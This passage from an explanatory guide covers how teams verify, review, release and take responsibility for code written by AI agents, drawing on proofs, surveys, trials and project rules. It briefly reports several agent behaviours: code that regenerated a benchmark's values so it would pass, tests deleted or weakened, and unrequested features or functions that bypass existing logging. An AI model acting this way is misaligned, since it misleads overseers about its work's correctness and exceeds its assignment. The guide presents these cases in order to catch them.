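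The fuzzers also found that a ZIP file with a stated size of several exabytes could crash the program by making it run out of memory. This fault was in lean-zip itself, in the code that reads ZIP files, about which the agents had proved nothing. "Verified library" therefore fairly described the compression code but not the whole library. Still, it is impressive that the proved code had no memory faults, since zlib has had them for decades.

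### What proofs can't cover

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and any unproved libraries work correctly. Tests can expose faults at any of these levels because they run the real program on a real machine. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, is sceptical of proof for similar reasons, according to Inc. Russia. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found faults. Wilson has a commercial interest in this view because he sells an alternative to proof, but lean-zip supports his point.

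Many requirements are also hard to state formally. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a clear error message or an acceptable design. Philipp's messaging client had to look acceptable and respond smoothly, and no proof could establish either. Even a precise specification covers only what its writers expected, and Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that goes wrong once people start using a program.

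Agents can also write the specifications. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Having agents write specifications is therefore a good way to look for bugs, but a weaker basis for accepting code, because the agent may have left out the most important requirement. According to Inc. Russia, the heads of the verification company Proofcraft warn that automating specifications can give developers a false sense of security.

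Proofs also need maintenance. Quentin Ochem, an executive at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, found that unchanged code he had proved correct seven years earlier no longer passed with the latest prover. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), he estimates that repairing the proof by hand would have taken several days, so he gave the job to an agent. This kind of repair suits an agent because the specification is already settled and the prover checks the result.

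### Where proof repays its cost

Proof is worth considering when a team can state the requirement precisely, the requirement rarely changes, and a hidden fault would do a lot of damage. Suppose that after testing and review a component has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would waste 2,000 hours, and a proof would rule out three-quarters of such faults. The proof saves 0.05 × 0.75 × 2,000 = 75 hours on average, so it is worthwhile if specifying, proving and maintaining the component takes less time than that. If the fault would waste only 100 hours, the saving is under 4 hours, which the team could easily spend agreeing on the specification.

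Four kinds of software often meet these conditions:

- **Parsers** read files from strangers, so attackers look for faults in them. A useful first proof is that no input can make the parser read outside its memory.
- **Cryptography** has exact published standards, and its faults can stay hidden for years. Microsoft is using Lean to verify its SymCrypt library.
- **Access control** has requirements such as "nobody opens a document unless a rule allows it". Amazon has verified the engine of Cedar, its language for such rules. A verified engine can't help if the rest of the program doesn't consult it, as with the unprotected PDF files in the Aporia study.
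- **Storage** must return what people saved, including after a crash. The key-value store that regenerated its benchmark's values would have failed a proof that it returns the last value stored, whatever that value is.

A team can also start with the weaker guarantee that Philipp used for most of his collection, which is that a program never overflows or reads outside an array. Proving this needs much less specification than proving that the program computes the right answer, and it rules out a large class of security holes.

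Tests suit features whose rules change every few months and code that depends on outside services. Review suits page layouts, wording and designs that other programmers will have to extend. For the password-reset page, the database can check a link and mark it as used in a single operation, and a test with simultaneous requests can confirm that the code uses that operation. This would take an hour or two. A team could also prove that no sequence of requests ever uses a link twice, but the proof would still depend on the database working as its makers describe.

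## Human review of generated code

Tests and proofs can show that a change does what somebody specified, but not that the company needs it or that its programmers will still understand it in a year. Teams have usually relied on a person reading the code to judge those things. Agents now write more code than people can read closely, so teams have to decide which code to read closely.

### What a reviewer has to establish

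| Question | Why passing tests don't answer it | Example from the password-reset page |
|---|---|---|
| Should this change exist? | Useless code can work perfectly | The agent adds a settings screen that nobody requested, and the team now has to maintain it |
| Do its assumptions hold? | The tests often share them | The code assumes that each email address belongs to one account, but some families share an address |
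| Does it fit the rest of the system? | Tests of new code rarely cover distant parts of the program | The agent writes a second email function, which skips the company's delivery log |
| Could someone maintain it? | Tests don't measure clarity | Nobody can tell why the code waits two seconds before checking a token |

Reviewers seem to spend more of their time on higher-level questions than they used to. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Of the developers who compared their reviewing now with their reviewing before AI-assisted coding, 71% said it had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Most also said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem.

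One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Another interviewee often finds extra features in AI-written changes and asks whether the author meant to include them, and the answer is often no.

### A reading order for a large change

Suppose an agent returns a 1,500-line change to the way an application stores passwords. Review tools usually list the files by name, which has nothing to do with their importance. A better order starts with whatever could lead to rejection soonest:

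1. Read the assignment and note what you expect to change. If the team doesn't need the change, stop here.
2. Look through the list of changed files. An edit to the billing code needs an explanation, and so does the absence of any edit to the login page.
3. Read the changes to the tests, starting with any that the agent deleted or weakened.
4. Read whatever would be hardest to undo, such as changes to the database, to permissions or to the libraries the program uses.
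5. Follow one password through the code, from the moment a customer types it until the database stores it. Then follow one that the program should reject.
6. Read a sample of what remains.
7. Read the agent's report and any AI review comments, and compare them with your own notes.

This order is based on reasoning, not an experiment. Leaving the AI's comments until last is the most debatable part, because an explanation can help a reviewer get started on unfamiliar code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 79% of the developers asked about their use of AI for review used it to understand a change or guide their reading. But Newman and colleagues also warn that a tool that directs people's attention may make them worse at finding defects on their own. Sumner kept the author's reasoning from his AI reviewers on the Bun port for a similar reason.

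### Spending attention by risk

The easiest way to improve a review is to make the change smaller. In the survey, 47% of developers said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. A team can tell its agents to deliver small changes and to keep mechanical edits separate from changes in behaviour.

Suppose an agent renames a function in 400 places and also changes how it treats an empty password. A reviewer who has read 200 identical edits may well overlook the password change. If the agent submits the renaming separately, a simple program can check it by repeating the renaming on the old code and comparing the results, so nobody has to read every edit. Any difference shows that the agent did something else as well. The reviewer can then concentrate on the password change.

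Someone who knows the code should read every changed line on critical paths, such as login, payments, permissions and data deletion. They should also read every changed line in tests and release scripts, because a fault there can hide faults elsewhere. For an ordinary feature, it may be enough to read the description, the tests and the main path through the code. For low-stakes work, the team can read a random sample.

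If a share f of changes is faulty and the reader recognises every fault, the chance that a sample of n changes includes at least one faulty change is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose an agent makes 400 renamings and a reviewer reads some of them, chosen at random. If 10% are faulty, reading 22 gives about a 90% chance of finding a faulty one. If 5% are faulty, the reviewer must read 45 for the same chance. Sampling works well for detecting common problems but poorly for finding a single bad edit. If only one of the 400 renamings is wrong, a sample of 45 has an 11% chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits code in which one missed fault does little harm. If the sample turns up a fault, someone should read the rest.

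Reviewers used to adjust their effort to the author as well, reading less closely when an experienced colleague had written the code. Some of the people Newman and colleagues interviewed said this no longer works, because they can't tell how much of the change the colleague has read. Reviewers can judge risk better from what the code does than from who submitted it.

### How many faults people catch

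The classic research on defect detection was about code inspections, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s. These were structured meetings with assigned roles, including a moderator. A modern reviewer usually reads a diff alone between other tasks, so results from those inspections are mainly of historical interest.

To measure how often reviewers catch faults today, researchers would give them a mix of sound and faulty changes without saying which were which, then record the faults they found and the time they took. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) used seeded defects in this way to test AI auditors, but it used human review to check the proposed labels. The researchers took 12 small programming tasks with formal proofs and made a defective version of each. The prover accepted all 24 versions. One of the researchers, an expert, then spent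 about five minutes on each of the 12 pairs and agreed with every label.

This expert knew in advance which packages were supposed to be defective, so a score of 12 out of 12 confirms that the test material was valid but does not measure how many defects a reviewer would find unaided. The AI auditors identified 10 of the 12 defects and accepted every sound package. With so few defects, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

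Other evidence about human reviewers is indirect. For example, METR's study of maintainers showed how inconsistently they judge the same code, but not how many defects they catch.

A team's estimate of its reviewers' catch rate is therefore a guess until it tests them. It can use the method described earlier for AI reviewers and put 20 old faults back into copies of the code. The faulty changes should arrive in the ordinary review queue, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested, and a block should prevent anyone from merging them. The team should also include sound changes and record how long each review takes. If reviewers find 14 of the 20 faults, their true catch rate is probably between 48% and 85%. That range is wide, but a team that had assumed 95% would still learn that its estimate was probably too high.

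### What reviewers say has changed

Newman and colleagues also asked developers whether particular problems had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began. Between 242 and 317 developers answered each question. Some reported a change, and the rest saw none.

| Problem | More common (%) | Less common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60 | 13 |
| The author couldn't explain or justify it | 49 | 26 |
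| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47 | 19 |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42 | 13 |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40 | 26 |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20 | 47 |

Descriptions improved, presumably because AI tools write them readily. But a fuller description doesn't help much if the author can't answer questions about it. When one reviewer asked authors about their choices, they replied that the AI had done it and they had left it that way.

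Most respondents said AI review tools had improved the quality and speed of their reviewing. But developers who used these tools found it no easier to keep up with the volume of changes, and on one measure found it slightly harder. The tools probably didn't cause the difficulty, since people with too much to review have more reason to try them. Still, the result suggests that an AI review tool alone won't clear a backlog.

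Developers also picked the two most helpful remedies they had tried or seen, excluding AI tools. The most common choices were having authors review their own changes before submitting them (27%) and giving reviewers more context about the author's intentions (26%). Both move work from the reviewer to the author, who should know more about the change.

These are opinions from one company, and nobody measured whether the remedies reduced defects. Only 9% of the developers the researchers emailed gave usable responses, and people who find reviewing frustrating may have been more likely to reply. The interviewees, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code, complained that the same mistakes kept coming back, but in the broader survey, more people said repeated mistakes had become rarer than said more common. A company that listens only to its busiest reviewers may therefore get an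 overly negative picture.

### How shallow review can make later reviews worse

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to explain how such problems affect one another. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and sampled 3,100 about code review. They used a language model to label the claims in each text, then built a causal theory from the labels, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

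In the theory, a heavier review load leads people to read less closely and catch fewer faults. Polished code has a similar effect because it looks trustworthy. Close reading is also how reviewers learn a program and improve their judgement, so a team that skims will later be worse at reviewing. The researchers call the missing knowledge "comprehension debt". When something breaks, somebody on the team then has to work out what the code does.

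The theory casts some doubt on the move towards reviewing design and intent. Reviewers who leave the details to AI may pay close attention to the architecture and still never learn how the code behaves. For example, a reviewer could approve a sensible plan for single-use password reset links without knowing where the program marks them as used. If links later work twice, that reviewer has to learn the code from the beginning to find the fault.

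Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory for others to test. Blog authors include enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. The 3,100 texts show that many people believe these mechanisms exist, but can't show how strong they are. The theory is useful because it suggests what to measure, such as whether people who skim a component take longer to repair it later.

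### The trial of 52 engineers

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides experimental evidence for one part of this loop, from a randomised trial of how AI help affects learning. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once, which none of them knew beforehand. All had used Python weekly for at least a year. They completed two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant, then took a quiz.

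The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01) and was widest on debugging questions. The quiz concentrated on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because the researchers considered these the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code.

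The gap is likely because the people without AI made more mistakes. According to The Decoder, they ran into more of Trio's error messages, which apparently helped them understand how it worked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later paper on AI and skill, notes that participants who delegated to the AI had the lowest scores. That comparison is weaker than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were struggling may have delegated more.

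The trial measured how well people learned something new in a short session. It did not show that experienced engineers lose skills, and nobody in it reviewed an agent's pull request. But the AI group did worst at recognising when code is wrong and working out why, which reviewers need to do. This supports Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that people keep doing some tasks an agent could do. Junior engineers, for example, could write and debug some code by hand in the parts of the program they will later review. This would slow them down today, although using AI saved little time in the trial.

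### Review rates in open AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured how often people review code in the public repositories of AI developers. It covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI authorship. The real share is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

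People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests without traces of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was usually lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. The table shows both calculations for three of the months.

| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed (%) | Dec 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 |
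|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI, every pull request counted equally | 80.0 | 79.8 | 78.5 |
| AI, every pull request counted equally | 78.6 | 61.9 | 70.4 |
| No trace of AI, weighted by contributors | 79.5 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
| AI, weighted by contributors | 74.2 | 74.6 | 78.0 |

Bodkin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a made-up example shows how it could arise. Suppose a project with 20 contributors merges 100 AI changes and 400 others, and people review 80% of each kind. Another project, with 2 contributors, merges 100 AI changes and 50 others, and people review 40% of each kind. Neither project treats AI code differently, but if every change counts equally, people reviewed 60% of the AI changes and 76% of the others, because half the AI changes come from the project with less review. If each project is weighted by its number of contributors, both rates are 76%.

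If this is the explanation, small projects that merge a lot of AI code are reviewing less of all their code, not just the AI code. But the weighted figures have margins of error of roughly six to ten points for AI changes, so a modest gap is still possible.

Forty-two accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, presumably with a lot of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by mid-2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

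By June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI changes and 46% for other changes. The median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. This suggests that people write about as many comments as before, but spread over far more code. Fewer comments per line may mean less attention, but AI reviewers may also have dealt with the minor problems first.

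Agarwal and colleagues found a more encouraging trend in another collection of public repositories. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. Agents' work therefore gets less independent review than people's if that developer counts as the author, but more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

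### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means little if the approver doesn't understand the system. They propose that independent auditors regularly select a piece of work at an AI laboratory and ask the people responsible to explain it. The meeting would come at short notice and last about 90 minutes. Participants could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

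At least one person would have to be able to explain each important aspect of the work, including the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its main choices. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field has trouble with that. If the team failed, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could explain it. Individuals would face no penalty, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

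A fictional example in the paper shows what an audit might find. A team has built a system that runs AI training experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team's leader explains the design well but wrongly says the system leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. The code fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Every pull request had passed its tests and received a review.

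An audit tests how well a team understands its system, so a team could pass even if the system had a serious bug. Audits also take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory staff's. Nobody has run a pilot yet, so it isn't known whether two auditors would give a team the same grade, or whether teams that pass make fewer mistakes.

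The method was designed for leading AI laboratories, and an ordinary company could hardly spend 45 hours of an auditor's time on one change. But it could borrow the central idea by having a colleague pick a merged change at random each week and ask its author to explain, without using AI, what happens when something goes wrong. If the author of the reset page can't say what happens when a customer opens an old link, someone should read that code again.

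### Should people stop reading code?

Some people already read little or none of the code that AI agents write. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite Martin Monperrus, a researcher who argues that coding agents supersede human inspection.

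The best argument for this view is that the alternative is often a hurried skim that catches an unknown share of defects. An hour spent skimming 2,000 lines might be better spent writing acceptance tests or trying out the product. AI reviewers can also read all the code, and some do well in tests. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports that automated checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of 65 defects deliberately planted in its scientific software.

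That reviewer was the best of several models at catching defects, but it also raised the most false alarms, rejecting 40 of 69 sound changes. Other models rejected fewer sound changes but caught as few as 31 of the 47 defects that reached them. The researchers chose the defects themselves, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the models catch faults that nobody anticipated.

For a team to stop reading a particular piece of software safely, four things would have to be true:

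- Its written requirements, or people trying out the product, would have to reveal the gaps that a good reader would notice, such as a reset link that works twice.
- Its automated checks would have to catch most faults of the kinds that have reached customers before, without sharing the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code.
- The faults that got through would have to show up quickly and be possible to undo.
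- Someone would have to be able to work out what the program did when it failed and the agents couldn't fix it.

A prototype that the company will throw away next month can meet these conditions, because very little depends on it. A port with a thorough test suite may nearly meet them. Code that controls access to customers' accounts usually fails the third condition, because a theft can go unnoticed and fixing the code would not reverse it.

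*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners, who combined written guidance for the agent, automatic checks and human judgement. One turned any rule that mattered into an automatic check, so reviewers could concentrate on what a machine can't judge. He also argued that people don't have to read every line if the system is "operationally explainable", meaning they can use logs, diagrams and other tools to reconstruct what it did when they need to. Another would accept a short-lived prototype whose code nobody had read, but wanted someone to understand every statement in a database migration.

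A third reported that review had fallen behind, and AI-written changes had built up for several months before anyone recognised the architectural problems. The team had to throw away a large feature and rewrite it.

Five interviews can show that such arrangements exist, but not that they work. Stolze analysed the interviews alone, and the practitioner who proposed operational explainability is a co-author of the paper. A team can test the idea by checking whether someone who has never read the code can find the cause of an old incident with the available logs and diagrams.

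A team that wants to stop reading generated code can start with one low-risk part of its software and have people fully read a random sample of the changes there. If a sample of 45 changes contains no serious fault that the checks missed, the true rate of such faults is probably below 5%. That may be good enough for code that produces an internal report, but people should keep reading changes to the login code, because the rate could still be close to one faulty change in 20.

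## Accepting, releasing and answering for the work

Even good checks leave some doubt about whether a change is right. Suppose, as in the earlier cost example, that 80% of an agent's changes are right and a check catches 70% of the defective ones. If the check raises no false alarms, it passes 80 good changes and 6 defective ones out of every 100, so about 7% of the changes that pass have undetected defects.

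Whoever accepts the work therefore decides on incomplete evidence. They can accept the change, reject it, ask for more evidence, or release it in a way that limits the harm if it is wrong. More evidence isn't always worth the time. Another hour of checking that would find half of the remaining defects is worthwhile only if a missed defect would waste more than about 29 hours.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

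The evidence a change needs, like the detail in an assignment, depends more on its risk than its size. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, points out that a one-line change to billing can be riskier than a much larger documentation update. The table illustrates how the company with the password-reset page might treat three changes.

| Change | Checks required | Who signs | How the company releases it |
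|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misspelled word on the reset page | The application builds, the diff contains only the corrected word, and someone looks at the page | The person who assigned the task | To everyone, in the next ordinary release |
| A new report that counts support requests by cause | Tests with expected totals from someone other than the agent, and a comparison with a week's requests counted by hand | A programmer, and the support manager who will use the figures | To the support manager for two weeks, then to the other managers |
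| A change to which staff can open customers' accounts | Written rules for who may open what, tests of both permitted and forbidden access, a close reading of every changed line, and a rehearsed way to undo the change | A programmer who knows the login code and the person responsible for customer data, neither of whom assigned the task | To test accounts, then to a few staff, then to everyone, with someone watching the access records |

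The report needs the hand count because a wrong total can look reasonable. If the agent's code leaves out requests that staff closed on the same day, login problems will seem to have fallen, and the company may cancel work that customers need.

These conditions belong in the delegation contract, since it is harder to insist on a hand count once the report is ready to use. The team also needs to watch for changes placed in the wrong row. Changing "30 days" to "300 days" in a refund policy is a text change, but it could commit the company to refunds it never meant to offer. A simple safeguard is to let anyone move a change to a stricter row, but only an approver for that row move it back.

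### Limiting the harm from a missed defect

A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release. The company can install its new reset page with the flag off, turn it on for staff, and turn it off again within seconds if something goes wrong. A rollback replaces the whole new version with the previous one. Monitoring software measures the live system, for example by counting failed logins, and warns the team when the numbers change. In a staged release, a small share of users get the new version first, and the team increases the share if the measurements stay normal.

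The harm from a defect that affects users one at a time is roughly

share of users × failures per hour at full release × hours until the team undoes the change

Suppose 2,000 customers log in each hour and a defect locks out 5% of those who have the new version. If the team releases to everyone and takes six hours to notice the problem and roll back, the defect locks out 100 customers an hour, or 600 in total. Releasing to 1% of customers first would reduce the total to 6.

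The team might take longer to notice one lockout an hour than 100 an hour. If the team took two days to notice, the defect would lock out 48 people, still 92% fewer than at full release.

Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If the defect affected only one login in 2,000, a day at 1% would send 480 logins to the new version, with a 79% chance that none would fail. A second day at 10% would send 4,800, reducing the chance of no failures that day to 9%. This is why teams increase the share in several steps.

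Small, frequent releases also help, because the team has less code to search when something breaks. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that merged code reaches its live systems in an average of 12 minutes. It says agents drive over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that over 19% go through without a human reviewer. It argues that speed makes this safer because each change is small and easy to undo. That seems right for faults that people notice quickly.

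A reset link that works twice causes no error messages or failed logins, so ordinary monitoring would not detect the problem. The team could count how often customers reuse a link, but anyone who thought to measure that would probably have written a test for it.

Staged release also can't contain some errors:

- **Corrupted data.** Only 1% of users may have the new code, but it can still overwrite a price list that everyone uses. Rolling back the code leaves the wrong prices in place.
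- **Leaked secrets.** If a page displays the password to a payment system, one visitor is enough to steal it. The company can replace the password, but it can't make a customer's medical history private again.
- **Irreversible payments.** A 1% release limits how many faulty refunds go out, but not the size of each one, and the company may never recover the money.

These risks need stronger evidence before release, along with the access limits, spending caps and separate backups described earlier. Rollback can also fail if the new version has converted the data to a format the old version can't read, so the team should rehearse the rollback on a copy of the data.

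### An operator who couldn't review the code

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes how a woman without formal software training had coding agents build a live platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling and payroll, supports note-taking, controls access, makes backups and runs audits. She could not have built it alone, and checking all its code was not realistic. The researchers reconstructed her methods from two interviews and six months of project records.

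She approved each plan before the agent started. After the tests passed, a second agent reviewed the change without having seen the conversation that produced it. She then tried the feature in a private staging copy and decided whether to release it. The agents never had access to live data. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without showing any of them the others' answers.

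She also checked her tests by having the failures they were meant to detect recreated on purpose, to confirm that the tests would fail. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. They later compared her collection of checks with 84 items from published security lists and US health-privacy rules, and found that it covered 69 of them. That is impressive for someone without training, although the lists are public and the models may have learned from them. This coverage also doesn't show that the platform was secure.

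Her worst problems were with the software that was supposed to show her whether everything was working. The last column of the table lists suggested remedies, which are not from the study.

| What the software reported | What was wrong | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the backup process had happened | This didn't establish that a usable backup existed | Restore the backup on a spare machine and open a known record |
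| No audit failure | The audit had stopped running | Raise an alarm if no result arrives on time |
| A pass rate for a set of checks | The rate left out checks that returned no result | Count every scheduled check, and treat a missing result as a failure |
| A job had failed | The job was only slow, and repeated automatic repairs disrupted operations | Alert a person instead of starting a repair |

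A report can overstate the pass rate if it leaves out checks that never ran. Suppose a system schedules 50 checks, of which 38 pass, 2 fail and 10 never run. Counting only the 40 checks that ran gives a pass rate of 95%, although only 76% of the scheduled checks passed.

The researchers distinguish results the operator could inspect directly from results she knew only through software reports. She could open the scheduling page and see whether an appointment appeared on the right day, but she couldn't see for herself whether the previous night's backup was usable. Staging worked well for the visible parts of the platform, and the clearest failures were in the parts she couldn't inspect.

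The method may partly explain that contrast, because the researchers looked specifically for incidents in which a check gave incomplete or misleading evidence. The study also covers only one project, and the operator helped design the process it evaluates. An approver can still use the distinction by asking, for each claim in a work package, whether they have seen the result or only a message about it. If they have seen only a message, they can often check the result directly. For example, they can restore a backup and look at the data, though this takes some time, or log in as a receptionist and try to open a record that receptionists shouldn't see.

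### What the records show about responsibility

The operator knew she had approved every release. In a larger company, someone may need to find out months later who approved a change and what they checked.

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined whether coding tools' published documentation and terms would let anyone do this. They collected 121 items, including documentation for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result, and divided responsibility into five dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to a change made with Copilot.

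| Dimension | What it covers | What GitHub's documents describe |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may cause the event | Only people with write access can use the agent, and neither the agent nor the person who assigned the task can approve the pull request |
| Execution | Who acted, and under which identity | Signed commits name the agent as author and the person as co-author, with a link to the session log |
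| Verification | Who must check, and whether anything stops the work until they do | A person must merge the change, but nothing records what that person examined |
| Consequence | Whether the provider or the user is responsible for the output | The user is, under the terms |
| Record | What evidence remains, and for how long | Commits and pull requests have no stated expiry, while the audit log lasts 180 days |

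The records show fairly reliably which account acted, but much less reliably whether anyone checked or understood the change. Someone who approves a change after reading it for an hour leaves the same record as someone who approves it without looking. GitHub's audit log doesn't show whether a submitted review was an approval or only a comment. The pull request's page normally does, so a team can often still find out who approved a change after the log entry has expired.

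The tools also differ in how they identify agents. Copilot's commits list the agent as the author, while Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the user's own account, with a label in the text. One Cursor product can approve pull requests below a risk threshold that the customer sets. In September 2026 GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot's code reviewer, which is off by default. Cursor's automations run under the account of the person who configured them unless the team moves them to a shared one, so an approval could appear under the name of someone who never saw the change. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating what its AI suggests.

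Many safeguards are optional too. Of the 15 mechanisms in Farrag and Saber's study that hold up work until a check takes place, 13 can be turned on or off, or sometimes bypassed. Farrag and Saber had to infer the default setting for nine of the 15 because the vendors don't clearly state it.

Farrag and Saber examined documents, not what teams do, and found no case in which a missing record caused harm. Documents can also be easy to misread, and later readings refuted five of the pair's eight original claims that something was undocumented. Their main point about approvals doesn't depend on those claims, however, because a click can't show what a person had read.

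A team can fill part of this gap by asking approvers for a short note on what they did and didn't check. For the reset link, it might read: "Opened a used link and sent two requests at once in staging. Read all of `reset.py`. Did not check the emails." A careless approver could invent this, but colleagues can question a specific claim later. It makes sense to require notes only for consequential changes, because people would soon paste in the same sentence if every spelling correction needed one.

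### Who has to sign

The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted code but requires a human to take responsibility for it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The project's document *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code. An assistant that finds a bug must say what it couldn't test and leave a human to send the report.

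The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to disclose which tools they used, and in some cases the prompts. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit. Individual maintainers can treat AI-generated work like any other, demand extra testing or reject it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who proposed written rules, did not commit to enforcing them. Enforcement would be hard because maintainers can't always tell that a tool wrote the code.

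Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, also allows AI tools but restricts who can submit the results. Authors must review and understand their code before asking anyone else to look at it. Two committers, contributors with special project rights, must vouch for each change, and an author who is a committer counts as one of the two. People who submit code they don't understand can lose their committer status, and can be banned if they do it again after a warning.

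Vercel, a web-hosting company, has a looser rule for its largest repository. Its agent labels each pull request as low or high risk, explains why, and approves the low-risk ones. High-risk changes still need a person's approval. Vercel reports that 58% of pull requests in the repository now merge without human review and that reverts have not increased. However, Vercel makes the agent and so has an interest in favorable results. For the reasons given earlier, a stable revert rate is also weak evidence that skipping human review is safe.

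The difference between these rules makes some sense. Vercel employs its engineers and can quickly replace code on its own servers. Kernel maintainers receive work from people they may never have met, and a faulty version can end up on machines the project doesn't control. A company that ships software inside medical devices should probably follow the kernel's rule even if it trusts its staff.

Some firms combine the two approaches. At Ona, which makes software for running coding agents, a bot approves low-risk changes but a person still merges them. Stark reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 5 minutes. This drop is expected, since the bot's approval counts as a first approval. The person who merges the change may not have read the code.

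Amazon is often cited as having a stricter rule, which it denies introducing. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, says that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon also says that none of the outages behind the story involved AI-written code, though in one case an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

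### Product liability in the European Union

An internal sign-off rule determines who answers to the company, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers what the company owes to people its products harm. The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and explicitly counts software as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

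An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive makes no exception for code that an AI agent wrote, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by blaming the agent.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that isn't used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. If a faulty app erased someone's family photographs, they might have a claim under the directive, but a business that lost its sales records would have to rely on other law. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability to injured people. It generally remains liable for defects caused by its own software updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

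Once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. Test results and approval notes could therefore matter in court, and a record of a skipped check might help the claimant. But a company without records would find it harder to show that its product was safe.

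Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from the law firm Reed Smith, reported less than four months before the deadline that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so.

Injured people generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but no later than ten years after the product reached the market. GitHub keeps audit log entries for 180 days, so a company that may need to show what it checked will have to keep its own copies for much longer.

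## Analysing a delegation episode

The records a company keeps in case of a lawsuit can also help its programmers learn from a delegation that went wrong. They learn more by working out who decided what, what those people knew at the time, and where an ordinary check would have exposed the mistake. People often stop before this, once they have found a culprit such as a careless reviewer or a weak model.

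### Five steps

1. Fix the episode's start and end.
2. Collect the prompts, the agent's permissions, its action log, the diff, its report, the results of the checks and any faults that appeared later.
3. List the decisions that shaped the result, and mark who made each one, on what authority and with what evidence.
4. Find the earliest point at which an available check would have exposed the error.
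5. Judge the decision to delegate separately from how the episode turned out.

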